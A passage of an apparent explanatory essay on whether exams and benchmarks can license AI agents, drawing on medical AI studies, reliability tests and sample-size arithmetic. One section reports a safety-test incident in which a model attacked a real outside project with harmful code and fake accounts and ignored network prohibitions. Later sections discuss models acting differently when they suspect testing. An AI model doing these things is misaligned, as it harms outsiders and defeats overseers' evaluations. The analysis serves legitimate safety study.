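Every model scored lower on the hospital cases than on the exam, and exam scores were a poor guide to how the models ranked on those cases. Llama 3 had the second-lowest exam score and the best hospital score. GPT-4's score dropped the most, partly because it often gave no answer to the real notes. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam and hospital accuracy works out to about −0.06, close to zero. But with only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive.

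On average, the models were right in about 45% of hospital cases when they had answered the matching exam question correctly, and 23% when they had answered it wrong. Knowing the answer on the exam therefore did go with knowing it for a patient, even though the exam was no use for choosing between models. Alaa and colleagues also argue that a correct exam answer barely predicts success on the matching cases, because accuracy on those cases is only slightly higher than a model's overall hospital accuracy. This seems too harsh on the exam, because the overall figure already includes those cases. It is better to compare them with the cases whose exam question the model got wrong.

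The study was presented as a proof of concept and has other weaknesses. It used the hospital doctors' decisions as the answer key, though another drug might have been just as good. Two cases can also share a diagnosis but little else. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models.

A different test, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), evaluated newer models on realistic cases. Its 100 cases, and 1,000 variants of them, are based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated how much good or harm would result from each of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases. The updated version includes models tested in mid-2026.

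Doing exactly what the AI advised, and nothing else, could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test. Most of these systems would probably pass a licensing exam, but their rates of potential severe harm differ more than eightfold.

These rates may be too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

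### When patients describe their own symptoms

An exam gives a model a complete description of the case, but in a clinic the model would get only what the patient thinks to type. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a randomized study by Bean and others that measured the difference with 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the right condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios when working alone, but people using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time.

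*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that people who used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ did no better than a control group without AI.

The gap may have arisen because participants left out something the model needed, or because the model named the right condition and they didn't choose it. An agent licensed to act wouldn't need the patient to choose from a list of diagnoses, so some of the gap might disappear, but the agent would still depend on what the patient told it. The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms better or worse.

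In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran a small test with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Physicians wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying as the patient says more. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

The three models did better when the patient used words that would appear in an exam question. One patient began by saying that his stomach hurt and he felt nauseous. Two of the models began with self-care advice, and one suggested a heating pad and ginger tea. The patient turned out to be a 60-year-old man with acute upper abdominal pain who planned to drink alcohol and go to sleep. A safe reply would have asked about signs of heart trouble. When another patient began with "chest hurt," all three models gave emergency warnings and asked questions.

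A short instruction to ask questions before advising stopped the early home-care advice in all 12 conversations, but the models didn't always ask the right questions. One vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which was the decisive fact, yet only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication. The test was tiny, with one run per conversation, and no doctors or nurses answered the same messages for comparison.

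*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a larger benchmark, found the same weakness. It tested 11 models on cases reconstructed from medical conversations. When the right move was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even when told which actions were available. Otherwise, they made decisions such as sending patients home or to the emergency room.

### What happened with real patients

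AI has done better in some real clinics. At an academic primary care practice, Google's conversational medical system, AMIE, took histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns and suggested possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were about as good overall as those of the primary care doctors, even though it couldn't see the patients' medical records. Its diagnoses also compared well with the final ones, which doctors had confirmed with tests. This is good evidence that an AI can take a useful history from a patient, but it comes from a feasibility study, and the paper calls for larger comparisons in more settings.

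The largest sample in the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* is 102,059 online primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of these visits, but they had seen the list before choosing, so the figure measures agreement with the AI, not the AI's accuracy.

The best evidence on how patients fare comes from a randomized trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who deliver much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 2025.

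Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the AI may have helped somewhat or not at all. Reviewers found no sign that it had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

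Expert reviewers also thought the officers with AI wrote better notes and made more appropriate treatment plans. Better plans ought to help patients eventually, but most patients in both groups recovered within two weeks, which left little room for improvement.

### Would AI do better without doctors?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI working alone will probably provide better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. They limit the claim to "cognitive" tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, and expect AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. In the article's opening, reprinted in Khosla Ventures' *Societal Innovation*, they name Robert Wachter as someone who disagrees. Wachter, who wrote the licensing proposal with Bergman and Emanuel, expects doctors using AI to provide the best care and AI-only care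 to be medicine's "economy class."

The claim that a doctor who checks a good AI's work will make it worse can be true when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99.9% of them right, and the doctor wrongly overrules 1% of the correct ones. The doctor adds about 100 errors and can fix at most 10. If the AI is right only 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors. The same doctor would then add only 90 errors, and would fix 500 by catching half of the AI's mistakes. Whether to keep the doctor therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong in real clinics, and we can't determine that from an exam score.

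Several experiments support them in part:

- Doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with ordinary resources, although GPT-4 alone did well, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In a 2026 trial that it also describes, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, but the teams did not clearly beat the AI alone.
- Wu and colleagues randomized the order in which 101 doctors handled cases with and without AI. AI improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone, often because they left out good suggestions the AI had made.
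- In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had warned of a serious problem. They rated 92% of its outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought that 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

The doctors in Wu's study also thought of things the AI had missed. If they had added all of the AI's useful suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. This suggests that doctors could outperform the AI if they used its advice better, which is a reason to redesign how they work together before removing the doctors.

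Most of the evidence for AI working alone comes from written cases. A *Nature Medicine* supplement, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), lists studies in which AI matched or beat doctors, but cautions that most used simulated or structured cases and so don't establish safety with real patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol made the same objection to the *JAMA* article. In an interview (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), Emanuel accepts much of this objection, saying that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics. He says missing rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding back studies in real clinics.

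Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but other researchers ran most of the experiments with doctors.

Sumant Ranji, one of Wu's co-authors, recommends caution for a different reason in his reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Research on the quality of care has long distinguished the process of care from its results for patients. The five tasks in the *JAMA* paper are all part of the process, as are the notes and plans that improved in Kenya.

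### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An exam normally records one answer to each question, but an AI agent's output varies from run to run, so it can handle a case correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose an agent renews a prescription correctly on 90% of independent runs. Its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At a clinic with 30 renewals a day, it would finish only about 4% of days without a mistake.

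Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and a program checks whether it made every necessary change and no wrong ones. Each of 18 models tried each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed all 20 times |
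|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

On an exam with one attempt per task, Claude Opus 5 would score about nine points higher than Kimi-K3. But Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks on every attempt, while Kimi-K3 did so for fewer than a fifth. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, which would look impressive in a demonstration.

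The runs were clearly not independent, because Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed almost half of the tasks all 20 times. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task and every run, it would do so on about one task in 3,500.

If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its work, testers can find that tenth and exclude it from the license. If the agent instead fails on a random tenth of its attempts, narrowing the license won't help, and somebody has to check the work. A regulator can tell which kind of agent it has only by giving it the same tasks many times.

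Checking the work can also be hard. In many of the failed runs, the agent made valid-looking changes and ended the conversation normally, so a customer or supervisor who saw only the conversation might have thought everything had gone well.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents become more reliable as models get better. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One set of tasks covered customer service, and the other, GAIA, covered general research and file handling. Their reliability score combines how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction, and how well its confidence predicts its success.

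Accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which attempts had failed. An agent needs that ability to hand the right cases to a human.

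The customer service results come from only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 had errors such as wrong answer keys. Neither study had people repeat the same tasks, so we don't know how much more consistent a human clerk would be.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A licensing board could apply this by requiring more consistency from agents whose work nobody reviews.

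These were still tests, with simulated customers and sample files. Very little evidence shows whether scores predict how well an agent does a company's actual work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reports that standard rankings poorly predicted how well 35 versions of mostly small models handled office data. But those tasks were also constructed, and Roig works for a company that sells AI to businesses.

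### Few systems have both scores and outcomes

Epic's sepsis warning system, which Bergman cites as a case where a vendor's good reports didn't hold up, performed much worse at a new hospital. Epic reported that the system gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time. When Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the figure was 63%. At a typical alert setting, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic's figures came from real patients, so they should have carried over to a new hospital more easily than an exam score would.

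No study seems to have compared the exam scores of several AI systems with their patients' outcomes. To measure how well scores predict outcomes, researchers would need both for many systems. The studies of doctors had exam scores and patient records for thousands of them. Alaa and colleagues had only seven models, and measured agreement with doctors' notes instead of what happened to patients. The Kenyan trial followed patients but tested a single assistant, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation.

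Even so, according to the Axios report on the *JAMA* article, the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that same week on evaluating generative AI in medical devices much as physicians are evaluated.

Better data will come slowly. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Their results appeared almost a year after they enrolled the last patient, and developers now replace models in less time than that. A board could get answers sooner by having experts rate an agent's decisions, which takes far fewer cases. But experts rated the treatment plans in the Kenya trial as better, and the trial still could not show that treatment failed for fewer patients.

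## Can an exam test judgment and not only knowledge of the right answer?

An exam can test part of a candidate's judgment. Psychologists and medical schools have spent decades writing tests of judgment, and some modestly predict how people later perform. But most share a weakness with ordinary exams, which is that candidates say what should be done but don't have to do it. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that an agent often called an attack harmful when they asked about it, yet kept attacking when they let it continue its task.

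### Ranking awkward options

A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and asks the candidate to rate or rank several responses. For example, a new doctor might be alone on a night shift when a nurse asks them to sign a prescription for a stronger painkiller for a patient they have never met. The patient is in a lot of pain, and the senior doctor is in surgery. The candidate ranks four responses: see the patient first, sign now and visit later, phone the operating room for advice, or leave the decision to the morning team.

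Experts rank the options beforehand, and candidates score more points the closer their ranking is to the experts'. A candidate who puts the worst option first loses far more points than one who swaps the best two. David Hunter's written test for private pilots worked in much the same way.

McDaniel and colleagues pooled many studies of situational judgment tests in 2007 and estimated a correlation of 0.26 with job performance, which means the scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance between workers. In Belgium, Lievens and Sackett (2012) followed 723 medical students who had taken a video version about dealing with people when they applied. The students' scores predicted their performance as interns seven years later and as doctors nine years later, and improved on the predictions from cognitive tests alone. Few licensing exams have comparably good follow-up data.

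Some of these tests ask what a candidate should do, and others ask what they would do. McDaniel's team found that both kinds predicted performance about equally well, but that answers to the "should" kind correlated more strongly with general mental ability. Neither kind suits an AI agent very well. The first rewards a model for having learned a lot of workplace advice, and the second relies on the model to describe its own behavior accurately, which models often fail to do.

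Chatbots already do well on tests of whether they know the right answer. In a 2024 German study, Mittelstädt and colleagues gave a test about social situations to five chatbots and 276 people, and three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people. This is good evidence that the chatbots know what experts recommend.

### How much should one new fact matter?

In a script concordance test, candidates judge how a new piece of information should change a clinician's opinion. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack in a woman with pressure behind her breastbone, and then learns that pressing on her chest makes the pain worse. The candidate rates how this changes the likelihood of a heart attack, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

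The test has no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes it first, and each response earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

credit = panelists who chose this response ÷ panelists who chose the most popular response

If nine of 15 panelists choose −1, four choose 0 and two choose −2, these responses earn 1, 0.44 and 0.22 points. A candidate who chooses +1 gets nothing. The panelists themselves would average 0.75 on this question. Even an expert will rarely get full marks on the whole exam, because that requires agreeing with the majority every time.

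The main evidence for the test's validity is that experienced doctors usually outscore residents, who outscore students. That pattern is consistent with a test of judgment, but some of it results from the scoring, which rewards candidates for agreeing with a panel of experienced doctors. There is much less evidence about whether high scorers' patients do better.

McCoy and colleagues published the largest comparison of AI models with doctors on such questions in *NEJM AI* in 2025. An earlier version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested the models on 750 questions from ten collections, which 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending doctors had also answered. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat students on several collections but scored below senior residents and attending doctors.

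The published study covered ten models. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of ways to score clinical reasoning, reports that even models trained to reason at length did much worse on these questions than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 or +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which McCoy's team took as a sign of overconfidence.

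They may be right, but the scale itself can produce such a result. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage warned in 2013 that candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale. A model that uses "much less likely" where a doctor would say "less likely" would lose points even if both would treat the patient identically. Researchers could check this by scoring only the direction of each answer. If the models then scored as well as the doctors, they would have been revising their opinions in the right direction but too far, or at least describing the change too strongly. Revising too far could still be dangerous, for instance if an agent stopped considering a heart attack because the woman's chest was tender.

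A newer benchmark, ER-Reason, builds such questions around emergency department cases. Jiang and colleagues report 787 questions in 194 cases that physicians wrote, with 2,555 physician annotations. That is only about three annotations per question, whereas a script concordance panel usually has at least ten members, so ER-Reason measures less precisely how far experts disagree.

The same models have done better on other tests of clinical reasoning. Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* reports on a study in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on several common reasoning tasks. The study included several hundred physicians, and its tasks included estimating probabilities and choosing treatments. Yet o1-preview trailed experienced doctors in the script concordance study. Both results can be correct because the tasks and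 comparison groups differed, but a licensing board that used only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions depending on which it chose.

### When the experts disagree

Script concordance scoring treats disagreement among experts as information. This is sensible when several answers are reasonable, but it can reward wrong answers when some of the experts are wrong. A candidate who agrees with the two panelists who chose −2 gets 0.22 points, whether those two are the only heart specialists on the panel or the two who would send the woman home.

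A board could drop every question on which the panel disagrees, but it would then lose many of the questions that need judgment. It could instead ask experts which answers are unacceptable and give full marks for any other answer. Doctors who disagree about the best treatment may still agree about which treatments are dangerous. Such a test can't distinguish an excellent candidate from an adequate one, but a candidate only needs to be adequate to get a license.

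Open-ended answers are harder to grade consistently, because graders disagree about how to interpret the answer as well as about medicine. Jiang and colleagues describe a tool called IDEA for grading the reasoning in doctors' notes. Agreement between its graders ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for giving a student feedback, but not for deciding someone's career. A revised version of the tool reached 0.84.

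AI can grade far more answers than doctors can, but simple agreement rates can overstate how consistent its grading is. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers. They would agree 82% of the time even if they chose which answers to pass at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 85% of the time, that is only 3 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, for a chance-corrected score of 0.17. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 AI graders in which simple agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than the chance-corrected score.

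Averaging can also hide the most important failures. In another study in the review, clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, each weighted by importance. AI models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety. Jiang and colleagues want missing an essential criterion to cap the total score, however well the model does otherwise. The practical test for pilots already works similarly.

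### Actors who play patients

In a simulated-patient exam, the candidate has to find out the relevant facts. An actor playing the woman with chest pain might mention her nausea only if asked. An examiner ticks off items on a checklist, such as whether the candidate asked if the pain had spread to the arm, and usually also gives an overall rating.

Checklists can penalize good judgment. A Canadian study by Brian Hodges and colleagues (1999) found that experienced doctors scored lower on them than residents did, probably because the experienced doctors went straight to the questions that mattered. Overall ratings from expert examiners avoid this problem but depend more on the examiner. Communication scores on Canada's version of the exam predicted later complaints to regulators.

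The actor can also turn up unannounced. Mohanan and colleagues (2015) asked health workers in rural India how they would treat a child with diarrhea, and sent actors posing as the parents of a sick child to their clinics. The workers were much more likely to recommend oral rehydration in the interview than to give it to the actors. So people also fail to do what they know they should, and a written exam would not have revealed this.

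AI has done very well in consultations with actors playing patients when the actors were expected. A study published in *Nature* in 2025 compared Google's AMIE, the system that later took histories from real patients, with 20 primary care doctors. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Everyone communicated by text chat, which suits a chatbot but which most doctors rarely use with patients. The actors also followed scripts, so each case had an answer that the actor could supply if the doctor or AI asked the right question.

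Models seem to be weaker early in a case, before the important facts are known. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 models, which were better at reaching a diagnosis from full information than at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models in the study's 29 cases consistently tended to settle on one diagnosis while others were still possible. A doctor who does this stops asking questions too soon. An exam that scores only the final diagnosis would not detect this problem, because by then the case has supplied the missing facts.

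### Knowing when to stop

Candidates score best on an ordinary medical exam by never handing over a case. The US licensing exam, for example, has no penalty for a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. To test whether an agent knows its limits, an exam has to offer "I would hand this over" as an option and penalize mistakes.

Suppose a right action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and handing the case over earns nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting is worthwhile only when:

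p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 9, the agent should act only if it is more than 90% sure. An agent that handed over every case would score zero and beat a reckless one, even though it would be useless in a clinic with no doctor. The exam therefore needs plenty of routine cases and a small penalty for handing them over. If the agent loses half a point for each unnecessary handover, it should act on a routine case when it is more than 85% sure.

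Someone has to choose these penalties, and the choice depends on the clinic, because calling a doctor is a much greater burden at Bergman's rural clinic than in a city hospital.

Some evidence suggests that models are poor at this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models held back from answering questions that had no good answer, for example because a key fact was missing. Extra training in reasoning made models about 24% worse at holding back, on average. In the study with the weighted criteria, models often left out essential items, including sending a patient for emergency care. But many of the tested models are old. An agent that answers too readily in a quiz might also still stop before taking a real action, and one that holds back in a quiz might not.

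### What the available tests leave out

Jiang and colleagues conclude that no existing instrument covers the whole of clinical reasoning. They found no method for scoring uncertainty that should change as a patient's record grows, and no test of whether a model notices that a later note replaces an earlier one, as when a hospital corrects a mistaken allergy. Related tests exist for narrower tasks. One checks whether models preserve a doctor's degree of certainty when they restate a document, for example by keeping "possible" as "possible", and the models did so less than half the time.

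An exam is weakest at testing whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its answer. Researchers deleted steps one at a time from three models' written reasoning about medical questions, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Some of the other steps may have mattered but repeated points made elsewhere in the reasoning. Still, an examiner who grades an AI's explanation may be grading text that had little to do with its decision, so the exam also has to test what the agent does.

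### The agent that knew better

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards. In the most serious run, after the permitted methods failed, the agent attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting harmful code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

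Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

Some of the exercises also accidentally tested whether a model would stop when it should. Because of a configuration error, their instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, so the right response was to report that the task couldn't be done within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the forbidden network anyway in seven of ten such runs.

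*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the agent attacked outsiders. The researchers replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access, starting just before the agent submitted the code and using the agent's own summary of its work so far. They added as many as 16 facts to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the agent continue or asked it questions about the situation.

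With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when the researchers let it continue, it was as likely to attack as before. Even with all 16 facts, it continued in all 25 replays, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

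The agent stopped in 22 of 25 replays when given a direct order, but in none when given facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. A licensed agent will need to work out many such limits for itself, because nobody can list every forbidden act in advance.

Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that its targets were real. It adds that the questions about harm and the continued attacks came from separate runs, so the agent did not call the attack harmful and then carry it out in the same conversation.

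A written exam is just as separate from practice. An examiner who asks whether an action would hurt anyone also raises the issue for the candidate. Among the models AISI tested, those that attacked had explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of their attacking runs. Airline pilots have a similar problem with surprise emergencies.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it took the project's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of human programmers use one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and every one supported going ahead with the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to confirm this.

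Several models showed the gap, but its size depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. A board that relied on one wording could easily overestimate or underestimate the problem.

### Two perfect scores

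Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behavior was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
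| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both get a perfect score on an exam that only counted attacks. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier or after a capability upgrade. These reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate, and AISI treats this part of the results as only indicative.

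Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have helped. AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models did better because they recognized the test.

### A candidate that recognizes the exam

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the simulated exercises.

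Awareness matters for a license if it changes what the agent does. Let a be the rate of serious errors when the agent thinks it is being tested, b the rate when it doesn't, and q the share of cases in which it thinks so. Its overall error rate is then:

qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose an agent makes no serious errors when it suspects a test and makes them in 10% of cases otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of exam cases, its error rate on the exam is 0.4%. In a clinic, where it might suspect a test in 1% of cases, its error rate would be 9.9%, about 25 times as high. These error rates are invented. If the agent erred equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the exam result would carry over to the clinic.

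cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this equality evaluation invariance and complains that Anthropic doesn't report enough to judge it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36%. But cheema says the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

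A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would at work, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it thinks no one can be hurt. In 89% of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But in July, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. AISI therefore advises testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

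Making the exam more realistic would help with honest confusion, but less with a model that was deliberately hiding something. UK AISI noted in an earlier study of sabotage that a sophisticated model might misbehave only when confident of success, and an exam might never offer it a good enough opportunity.

### People behave better when watched, too

Supporters of exams can reply that human candidates know they are being tested and behave accordingly. People who text while driving don't do it during a driving test. In a 2014 study at a Toronto hospital, staff used the hand sanitizer about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Few people would qualify for a license that required them to act the same whether or not anyone was watching.

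The reply is fair, and it shows that exams overstate how well people behave, too. But society has other reasons to trust the people who pass. A doctor who cuts corners after the exam can be sued, lose a career and lose the respect of colleagues. The doctor also has a record of conduct that began long before the exam, and some of it is informative. For example, reports of irresponsible behavior at medical school predicted later discipline.

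A new AI model has none of this to support its score, although the risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives its developer a reason to test carefully. A board also can't ask people who have taught and worked with the model for years how it behaves day to day. The operator's log of an agent's work could eventually provide that evidence, but only for the version that did the work.

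## How many test cases would show that an agent is safe enough?

The number depends on how rare serious errors have to be. If an agent gets through 300 cases without a serious error, a licensing board can be fairly confident that the agent makes such errors in less than 1% of cases. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the board would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble the agent's real work and that its errors are independent of each other. They also apply only to the version that took the test.

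### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases. Its chance of avoiding one in a single case is 1 − p, and its chance of avoiding them in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The board wants to know how large p could be before a flawless result becomes surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

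p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. The exact figures are 299 cases for a rate of 1% and 299,572 for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Flawless cases | Highest error rate the result leaves plausible | Errors in a million decisions at that rate |
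|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. The 95% confidence means that an agent with a true rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a flawless result, not that this agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

A few hundred cases are enough to detect common errors, a point Kaur makes against people who dismiss safety tests altogether. In the study by Wu and colleagues, following the best AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases. An agent with that error rate would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of completing 300 cases without a serious error. But a flawless result on 520 prompts is only weak evidence against an error rate near 1 in 1,000. By Kaur's figures, if a model was equally likely beforehand to have a rate of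 0.1% or 0.05%, that result would lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software that learns by trial and error, calculates that 45 flawless cases are enough to show an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If the agent makes one error, the board needs 77 cases in total.

An exam that allows no serious errors would also fail some good agents. An agent that averages one serious error per million cases is ten times better than a standard of 1 in 100,000 requires, yet it would fail a 300,000-case exam about a quarter of the time.

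The board still has to choose a standard. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the levels in a general industrial safety standard for systems that people use only occasionally. The strictest level allows about one failure in 10,000 uses, and an agent would have to pass 30,000 cases without a failure to show that it meets that level.

### Cases that are too easy or too alike

Suppose one patient in 1,000 at a clinic has a heart attack that looks like indigestion, and the agent misses every one. If the board draws 300 exam cases at random from the clinic's patients, there is a 74% chance that the exam includes none of these heart attacks, and the agent could then pass.

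The board could instead write 300 cases of this kind. If the agent handles all of them safely, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such heart attacks. Since only one patient in 1,000 has one, that would be at most about one miss per 100,000 patients. Showing the same thing with ordinary patients would take 300,000 of them. But the board has to think of the danger first and know roughly how common it is, and it still has to test the agent on everything else.

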